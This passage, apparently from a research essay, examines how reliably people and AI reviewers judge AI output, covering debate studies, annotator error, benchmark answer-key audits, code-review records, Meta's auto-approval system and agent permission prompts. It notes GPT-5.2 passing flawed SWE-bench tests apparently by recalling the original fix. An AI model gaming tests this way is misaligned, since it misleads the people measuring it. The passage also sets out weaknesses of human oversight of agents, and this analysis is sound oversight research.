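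Discussing the debate with other people then produced no clear further gain in accuracy. In the group of 127 who did so, accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

A 600-word debate takes about two and a half minutes to read, so the amount of reading can't explain why 42% of the first group still chose the false answer with both cases in front of them. Prior beliefs seem to have been part of the reason. Among people who began with a false view of the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to only 44.4%. Among those who began with a true view, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

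*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested debate on people with differing beliefs about the pandemic, using 121 claims about COVID-19. According to Carro and colleagues, those people gained less from debate than participants in their own study but were more accurate to begin with. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because people hold weaker views about them, and weak views may be easier to correct.

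Several differences between the two debate studies could explain the gap between 84% in New York and 58% here. One is that Michael and colleagues' judges could trust that a quoted sentence was in the story, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had to decide which debater to believe, because they were told not to look anything up. That explanation would fit the fact-checking study, where quotations from real web pages helped and arguments for both sides didn't. But the judges in New York could also ask questions, learned the right answer after each debate and had human debaters.

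Liu and colleagues provide further evidence that judges go wrong on material they have read. Their judges had to open every turn of a debate in sequence and could earn a bonus for the right verdict, but manipulative rhetoric swayed them anyway.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

People in most of these experiments were amateurs at the task, but in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), both the original reviewers and the people who assessed their reviews were scientists. The researchers split the published peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals into single criticisms, such as a missing comparison in one figure. They also had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence.

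| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well-supported criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers were rarely wrong about the faults they raised, but every reviewer left out many faults. On average, one human reviewer raised about 26% of the criticisms that another made of the same paper. About 26% of the AI models' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had written, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. So experts who had read the paper did not mention faults that other experts accepted as real once a model pointed them out.

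Reviewers may have left out those faults because they overlooked them, ran short of time, or decided they weren't worth mentioning. The last reason probably explains some of the omissions, since the scientists rated these criticisms as highly significant somewhat less often than the AI criticisms that people had also made. The study didn't test whether journal editors or reviewers make better decisions when they have an AI review.

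Adding more AI reviewers would help less than one might hope, because they tend to notice the same things. Two AI models made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Together, the three models criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had picked out, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. An AI critic may therefore direct an expert to the right part of a paper without identifying the problem she would have found there.

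A reviewer still has to reject the 14% to 18% of AI criticisms that are wrong, and specialists found this difficult. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms. Each pair agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time on average, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because both accepted nearly all the criticisms. From the published agreement statistics, we estimate that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other did so only about 36% of the time. The scientists spent an average of about seven minutes on each rating, and they only had to judge whether the fault the AI described was real, not find it themselves.

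## Audits of labels: how often careful readers are wrong

The scientists who rated criticisms of research papers agreed with each other 85.8% of the time, though chance alone would have produced about 80%. They were annotators, people who attach a verdict to an item so that others can train or score a model with it. Annotators normally have the whole item in front of them, so unread text explains few of their mistakes, and their error rate is a better measure of judgment than a busy team's records. The measure is still imperfect, because annotators may be careless and somebody has to decide which label was right.

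### Slips, ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Suppose an annotator has to mark the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" as accurate or inaccurate. She finds the right web page, sees the year 1932 and clicks "inaccurate" by mistake. She would probably correct this slip if she saw the item again.

The bridge may instead have opened to trains in 1932 and to cars in 1934. Two careful people could then give different labels because the question doesn't say which opening it means, and only a clearer question would make them agree. Or the labeler may rely on a page about another bridge with the same name because she doesn't know there are two. Rereading the page won't help her, but someone who knows the area would see the mistake.

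GPQA, the set of expert-written science questions, gives a rough idea of how common slips are. Rein and colleagues report that the experts scored 65%, or 74% without the clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight, so about a quarter of their errors were slips. Gaps in their knowledge and faulty questions probably explain some of the rest.

### Agreement beyond chance

When there is no reliable answer key, researchers often compare annotators with each other. The share of matching verdicts is misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, if two reviewers check the same 100 answers and each flags ten, they agree on 80 answers even if they flag none of the same ones.

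| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds good. But if each had flagged ten at random, they would both flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on about 82 anyway. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

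κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both reviewers had flagged half of the answers and still agreed on 88, we would expect them to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.76. For the scientists who rated criticisms of papers, kappa is about 0.29.

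Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Two reviewers with the same misconception about file paths will both approve the bug in the /safedir change. To find mistakes that annotators share, someone has to check the labels again with better evidence.

### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, is a set of multiple-choice questions that students collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues re-checked 5,700 of them by hand, 100 from each of 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error. Because the error rate varies so much by subject, some of the errors may have come from a few bad sources that nobody had examined closely. The overall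 rate is therefore a poor measure of how often careful readers are wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is a newer test that specialists wrote to be difficult for AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, compared the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions with the scientific literature and estimated that published evidence directly contradicts about 29% of them. The exam's makers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that about 18% were in dispute. In the original review, the makers had told reviewers that they didn't need to verify an answer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. Those reviewers read the questions, but many errors may have survived because a proper check took longer.

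The most detailed audit is of SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in Python projects. Each item pairs a description of a problem with the tests that came with the original human fix. A model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests, so the tests serve as the gold label.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a first round of checking by 93 developers who had Python experience and had passed a qualifying test. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 problems. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of its three reviewers raised a serious flag. This eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

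That rule catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If each of three developers wrongly flags 10% of sound problems and their mistakes are independent, the rule will remove 27% of the sound problems. OpenAI accepted that it was probably discarding too many problems, because it wanted to be confident in the ones it kept.

Many of those problems were still flawed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team verified every flaw the engineers reported.

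| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. A programmer who solves the problem but names the function something else fails before the tests check her solution. In another problem, the original fix corrected three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three.

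OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the 500 were flawed. The other 362 may contain more, since a model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to release notes for the parameter that the tests required.

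We can use these figures to estimate how well the three-person panels did in 2024. About 539 of the 1,699 problems survived the first round, and the panels removed the other 1,160 or so. If 16.4% of the surviving problems were flawed, the panels missed about 88 flawed problems. They caught at most 93% of all the flawed problems, and that is if every problem they removed was flawed. If only half of the removed problems were flawed, they caught 87%.

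Neither example flaw takes rare knowledge to understand. The developers in 2024 had both the description and the tests, and could have noticed that a name in one was missing from the other. But looking for such a mismatch is a much more obvious step after a capable model has failed repeatedly, and the 2024 developers had no way of knowing that would happen. The engineers in 2026 also had more colleagues on each problem and support from a second team. Because OpenAI changed all of these conditions at once, we can't tell from the audit whether the first developers lacked time, effort or a reason to be suspicious.

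### Experts choosing between research proposals

Some judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes and revised their scores.

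The next table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Someone who chose at random would match about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any discussion, specialists who had read the same short texts agreed barely more often than if they had tossed coins. Talking to a colleague didn't improve their overall agreement with people outside the conversation. It may have improved agreement on the verdicts they felt strongly about, which rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure rests on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

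Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
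| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings are slips, and more time or care would probably prevent many of them. Confusing text and unclear questions account for 11%, and missing knowledge for 9%. The two largest causes don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Whether a technique will generalise is a factual question, but perhaps nobody will know the answer until someone runs the experiment. Even then, people may still have different priorities, and hiring a more expert reviewer wouldn't settle that disagreement.

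To test AI models, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals with a clear winner, meaning that one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the gold label for each is that single researcher's preference.

For many pairs, no suitable second person had scored both proposals, so they had to estimate how often a second person would agree rather than measure it directly.

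1. For each proposal, pick at random one of the two researchers who scored it but did not discuss it with the researcher behind the gold label.
2. Compare the two scores and leave out the pair if they are equal.
3. Count how often the proposal with the higher score is the one that the gold label favours.

Agreement was 77% across 85 pairs. Baig and colleagues think this is slightly too low, because different people may use the scoring scale differently. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Leaving out ties, however, raises the figure. If the seven missing pairs were ties and each counts as half an agreement, 77% falls to 75%. These figures don't measure how often researchers pick the better proposal, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

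The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The margin of error is about ten points for each model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Unlike the models, the people had talked to a colleague before they gave their final scores.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. By our calculation, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Better instructions or training might fix this, but for now a team short of expert reviewers can't expect a model to reproduce experts' preferences.

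People agree more about ordinary chatbot answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that two people preferred the same answer 81% of the time, excluding ties. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 73% agreement among the contractors whose ratings they used to train OpenAI's early InstructGPT models. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.62 and 0.45. Both come from much weaker models, whose answers probably differed more obviously in quality.

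### What five votes should achieve

If annotators make different mistakes, a majority vote should remove most of them. We can test this with Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, which had an average of 5.5 usable ratings for each of its 1,918 sentences. Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote matched it 80.6%.

The following calculation is ours. Suppose that five raters judge each sentence, that every rater has a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

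0.751⁵ + 5 × 0.751⁴ × 0.249 + 10 × 0.751³ × 0.249² ≈ 0.90.

Six raters would also reach 90% if ties were broken by a coin flip. The actual vote improved on a single rater by 5.5 points, but the gain would have been nearly 15 points if the raters' mistakes had been independent.

Two features of the data could explain a little of the shortfall. The researchers marked ties as "Inaccurate" instead of breaking them at random. If half of the sentences had six ratings and every tie among them was marked wrongly, we would expect a score of about 86%. Some gold labels may also be wrong. If a tenth of them were, five independent raters would again score about 86%. Neither explanation lowers the expected score to 80.6% without much more extreme assumptions, so raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

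Whether more raters would help depends on why their mistakes coincide. The calculation assumed that all sentences are equally difficult, but two other possibilities fit the observed scores about equally well.

| Assumption about the sentences | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Raters are right 88% of the time on three quarters of them and 35% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 78% |
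| Raters are always right on 38% of them and right 60% of the time on the rest | 75% | 80% | 87% |

In the second case, a quarter of the sentences mislead most people, perhaps because the first search result is out of date. Adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those sentences, and the majority is slightly less accurate with fifteen raters than with five. In the third case, most of the sentences are hard but not misleading. Each rater does a little better than guessing, so the majority slowly becomes more accurate as votes are added. The two published averages can't distinguish these cases, but fifteen ratings for each of a few hundred sentences probably could.

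Even in the third case, a company would have to triple the number of raters to gain about seven points. In the later round of the same study, practised raters working alone did slightly better than a majority vote of about five novices, so one experienced fact-checker may do as well as several new ones.

### Whether annotators were just in a hurry

Many annotation jobs pay by the item, which rewards working fast. A high error rate could then result from haste, in which case it would be weak evidence of what annotators can recognise.

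Payment by the item doesn't explain the results of the two studies with the most detailed figures here. Jain and colleagues recruited people for one or two hours at a time. They used only each person's first 28 ratings so that differences in speed wouldn't affect the results. Baig and colleagues paid researchers professional rates for their time. People can still be careless on an hourly wage, though, and the researchers had only six minutes per proposal, which isn't long for a decision about months of work.

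Experiments that vary pay test more directly whether mistakes come from haste or low effort. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, offered online workers different amounts for simple tasks such as putting images in order. Higher-paid workers completed more tasks, but no more accurately. The extra money didn't depend on accuracy, so it gave them little reason to slow down. Jain's team did reward accuracy, and unaided raters who could earn the bonus made fewer mistakes on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Haste or low effort therefore caused some of the mistakes, but about a third of these raters' verdicts on those sentences were still wrong.

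Knowledge made a much larger difference on GPQA, where experts scored almost twice as high as skilled outsiders who had plenty of time and incentives to answer correctly. But those questions were designed to be hard for outsiders, while anyone with a search engine could check many of the sentences from Gemini. To compare the causes fairly, researchers would have to give the same items to experts and non-experts, and randomly assign some of each group more time or a reward for accuracy.

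## Workplace records: what happened when AI output outgrew review

Company reviewers have to deal with whatever their colleagues produce, while annotators and experiment participants work through a fixed set of items. In 2025 and 2026, that output grew very fast. Company records cover months of ordinary work, so they show what reviewers do when they fall behind. But ordinary pull requests have no verified correct verdict to compare reviews with, so the records are far better at measuring how much people reviewed than how well they judged it.

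### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

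| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, even though the percentages fell. Multiplying the shares by the volume gives a rise of about two thirds in the number of pull requests with a written human comment, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

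The problem was probably, to a large extent, a shortage of reading time. But the typical reviewer was commenting on three changes a month at a company where the average developer wrote 44. People could have reviewed more if they had written less, and the company had set a target for writing. Naito's inequality treats the available reviewer time, C, as given, but here it depended on what work management counted.

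The silent approvals are harder to interpret because He and colleagues had timestamps for reviews but no record of how long anyone spent reading. Their data can't distinguish reviewers who put little effort into checking from those who checked quickly and competently.

Volume may not have been the only cause of the delays. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others that the same author opened in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to be merged. A long queue should delay an author's AI-written and hand-written changes about equally, so the extra delay suggests that reviewers found the AI-written changes harder to judge, or were less keen to finish judging them. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled pull requests but didn't ask for more rounds of revision.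 The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that line counts don't capture.

Review had not returned to its old speed by 2026. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the slowest tenth got faster again in 2026, but only because a growing share of them received no human comment.

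### Why reverts stayed flat

When a merged change causes trouble, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. If human review had been stopping many faults, cutting review should have led to more reverts, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

Perhaps human review had never caught much. The next table shows how much escaped faults per pull request should have risen as human coverage fell, for three detection rates. It assumes that AI reviewers caught nothing, that the quality of code before review did not change, and that people chose what to review without knowing where the faults were. The last column assumes that only reviews with a written comment catch anything.

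| Detection rate of human reviewers | Rise if every human review counts | Rise if only commented reviews count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 9% | 6% |
| 60% | 27% | 14% |

Nobody would notice a 2% rise in a noisy monthly figure. So if human reviewers miss nine faults in ten, we would expect reverts to look flat even if the AI reviewers were useless. A one-in-ten detection rate is lower than in most of the experiments on unaided reviewers, but those participants knew researchers were studying how well they checked.

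AI reviewers may instead have offset the loss. In the worst case in the table, they would have had to catch about 31% of faults, independently of what people caught, to cancel out the 27% rise. That seems possible, given how well CriticGPT did on planted bugs two years earlier. However, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. If that was true of this company's tools, their 84% coverage would be a poor guide to how many faults they stopped.

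A third possibility is that more faults did get through but developers didn't revert them. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and the hole in the /safedir check might go unnoticed until an attacker used it. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, which takes little effort with AI. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.

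He and colleagues did test for new bugs. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so authors seem to have been more active in general, not just in fixing bugs. The researchers didn't check whether the fix touched the same files, and their test misses any fault that takes longer than two weeks to surface. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

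The code may also have improved before it reached review, since better models came out during the study. Or people may have stopped reviewing the changes least likely to go wrong. In either case, reverts could stay flat even if human reviewers were good at catching faults and AI reviewers were not.

The company could find out whether more faults escaped review, because the merged code from both periods still exists. Experts could examine random samples of changes from early 2025 and early 2026 without knowing which period each came from. If 5% of merged changes were faulty in the first period and the true rate was 27% higher in the second, they would need about 4,600 changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At fifty minutes per change, the pace of the contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues, this would take one person about four years.

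Finding out who catches faults would take much less work. The company could plant 200 known bugs in ordinary pull requests, send half to people and half to AI reviewers, and remove any missed bugs before release. A hundred bugs each would easily be enough to distinguish a 10% detection rate from a 60% one. If people caught few of the bugs, their review had been worth little all along. If the AI reviewers caught about as many as people did, they could plausibly have replaced them. Neither result would show whether reverts are a good measure. For that, the company would still need at least a smaller expert audit, or records that trace each later incident to the change that caused it.

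### Firms where review became slower and closer

One company with an unusual target may not be representative of others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the two economists can compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. Their November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the study's main estimates of what happened after firms adopted coding agents.

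| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks in the firm's tracking system | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The estimates changed as the data grew. In the August version, which covered 718 firms, agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%, but Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks. In both versions, they describe code review as the bottleneck.

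At these firms, the extra code mostly caused delays, while at the company with the doubling target it reduced review coverage. These firms had a much smaller increase in code to handle. Their review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each change got about 6% more of it, whereas at He and colleagues' company the number of reviewers per pull request fell by half. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to more code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. He adds that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and that bug reports are very different from a count of outages.

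Each change also seems to have become harder to judge. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, as expected from a queue. But the review itself also took 58.5% longer, although lines of code per pull request rose by only about 6%. According to the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision, and Chen and Stratton's model allows for AI lowering the quality of what reaches the reviewer. Reviewers then have to find and explain more faults, which takes time even when they recognise every fault immediately. Review times in such records usually include lunch breaks and other work, though, so the rise doesn't measure extra reading time.

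Hiring more reviewers may do little to shorten this queue. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. New reviewers have time to read but lack that knowledge, so a team can be short of both people to read the code and people able to judge it. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, points out that review is also how developers learn about one another's code. A company that hands most review to AI shortens the queue now, but in a year it may have fewer people who can judge a difficult change.

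Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A manager can shorten the time to approval by making changes easier to understand or by approving them with less scrutiny, and Woodruff notes that a dashboard shows the same improvement either way.

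Work other than review can also hold back finished software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the human-led tasks that come after coding, which include more than review.

### Automatic approval at Meta

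Meta had the same problem on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the average number of significant lines per change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply that each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Meta doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

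Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a person. For most AI-written changes it works as follows.

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. Only changes below a set risk level continue.
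3. A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe and find no sign of a bug, security hole or other risk.
4. The change merges after a delay in which a person can still reject it. Changes that fail any step go to a human reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The paper also gives a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be right as written. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

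RADAR chooses safe changes before its AI reviews them, so its results don't show that the AI reviewer is fifty times better than a person. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, the unflagged changes would cause incidents about one thirteenth as often as the flagged ones, even before any review. The rules and stricter risk levels could account for much of the remaining difference. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal.

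Meta gives more direct evidence about human judgment in a footnote. Experts examined the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught them. If so, it supports the idea that human review catches little, at least among faults that get past all the other checks. People who already know the cause of a failure tend to think it was easy to see, so hindsight should have made the experts more likely to say that a reviewer would have caught the faults. However, they were assessing their own employer's system, and Meta doesn't say how many incidents there were.

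RADAR is a sensible remedy if time is the limit, because it leaves reviewers more time for risky changes. Meta's figures don't show whether reviewers judge those changes any better with the extra time. Meta could measure this by sending a random sample of eligible changes to people as well as to RADAR and comparing the faults each found.

### Permission prompts

People using AI agents often have to check much smaller pieces of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally requests approval before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. It gave the figure when introducing a mode in which another model decides which actions may go ahead.

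A careful person will approve nearly everything if nearly everything is fine, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people click "yes" without looking. The table shows three invented cases with 1,000 requests each.

| Case | Harmful requests | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Approval rate | Harmful ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, careless agent | 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 0 |
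| Careful but fussy reviewer, better agent | 20 | 18 | 52 | 93% | 2 |
| Inattentive reviewer who rejects at random, better agent | 20 | 1 | 69 | 93% | 19 |

The approval rate is the same in all three, so it can't be used to work out how many harmful actions get through. In practice, users also refuse harmless requests because they have changed their minds or want the agent to try something else, which makes the rate even less informative. Assessing users' judgment requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

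The time between a request for approval and the click would give some evidence of the reviewer's effort. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about two words in half a second, so anyone who approves a long, unfamiliar command that fast hasn't read it. But an experienced programmer may recognise a familiar command at a glance, so a quick approval of one doesn't show a lack of care.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

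Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That may well be a better use of attention than answering a long series of prompts. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are checking better. Users who have turned off the prompts can stop a bad step only by interrupting, so some of the interruptions may replace refusals they would have made when prompted. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and they probably give the agent harder work.

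Watching an agent work also requires the person to pay attention to it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who divides her attention equally among three agents sees at most a third of what each does as it happens. She can still inspect the finished work and fix a badly written function, but by then it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a folder.

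### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, reviewers can avoid most of the reading without relying on a risk score or a second AI's opinion. A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so a proof of a million lines needs no more human attention than one of a hundred.

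On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. According to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, about 45% of the papers (around 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. Somebody has to read the arguments in the other 397 or so, or turn them into code first.

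The withdrawals illustrate what a kernel is for. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in the middle of a long calculation, even though it is easy to understand once someone points it out. If a step in a formal proof depends on the wrong sign, the kernel will normally reject it. But if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, and the altered statement happens to be true, the kernel will accept a valid proof of it even though it isn't the theorem anyone meant to prove.

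People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. Small conventions can change the meaning. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a looks true, but it is false there when a is 2 and b is 5. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its assumptions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. In a research paper, the two conflicting assumptions may be on different pages, and only a specialist might notice that together they exclude every case of interest.

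The same gap exists for software. A developer could formally prove that the faulty function from the /safedir example opens only files whose path starts with "/safedir", and the proof would be correct, but the bug would remain. With a formal proof, the reviewer has to read only one line, the property being proved, but the proof doesn't correct his idea of what that property should be. It may help him a little, since he can give that line his full attention.

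For a theorem with a short statement built from standard definitions, this leaves reviewers very little to check. Mathematicians have used the usual definition of a prime number for so long that an error in it is almost unimaginable. New theories are harder to review because a paper may introduce dozens of definitions, any of which can be subtly wrong. Reviewers need more expertise per line for these definitions than for the proof, but they have far fewer lines to read.

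Journals and conferences also have to judge more than correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

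The limit of five is the kind of remedy for volume that Naito recommends. It stops one person with a good model from submitting fifty papers, but it doesn't stop more people from submitting a few each. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so of previous years. There might have been more without the limit.

The other rules are mostly about effort and understanding. An author who has to put her name to a public submission has a reason to check it before the reviewers do. The video tests whether anyone understands the result, which a formal proof can't do. It won't reliably reveal an error, since people can fluently explain a false proof they believe, and watching it adds to the reviewers' work.

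Even if every submission came with a checked proof of the right statement, the committee would still have to decide which of the 1,665 were worth presenting. When AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study made similar choices between research proposals, they agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Theorists may judge finished theorems better than those researchers judged proposals.

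## Surveys and interviews: what reviewers say holds them back

Company records rarely show why a reviewer approved a change without comment. Researchers can ask reviewers directly, and most of those who answer say they have too much to review.

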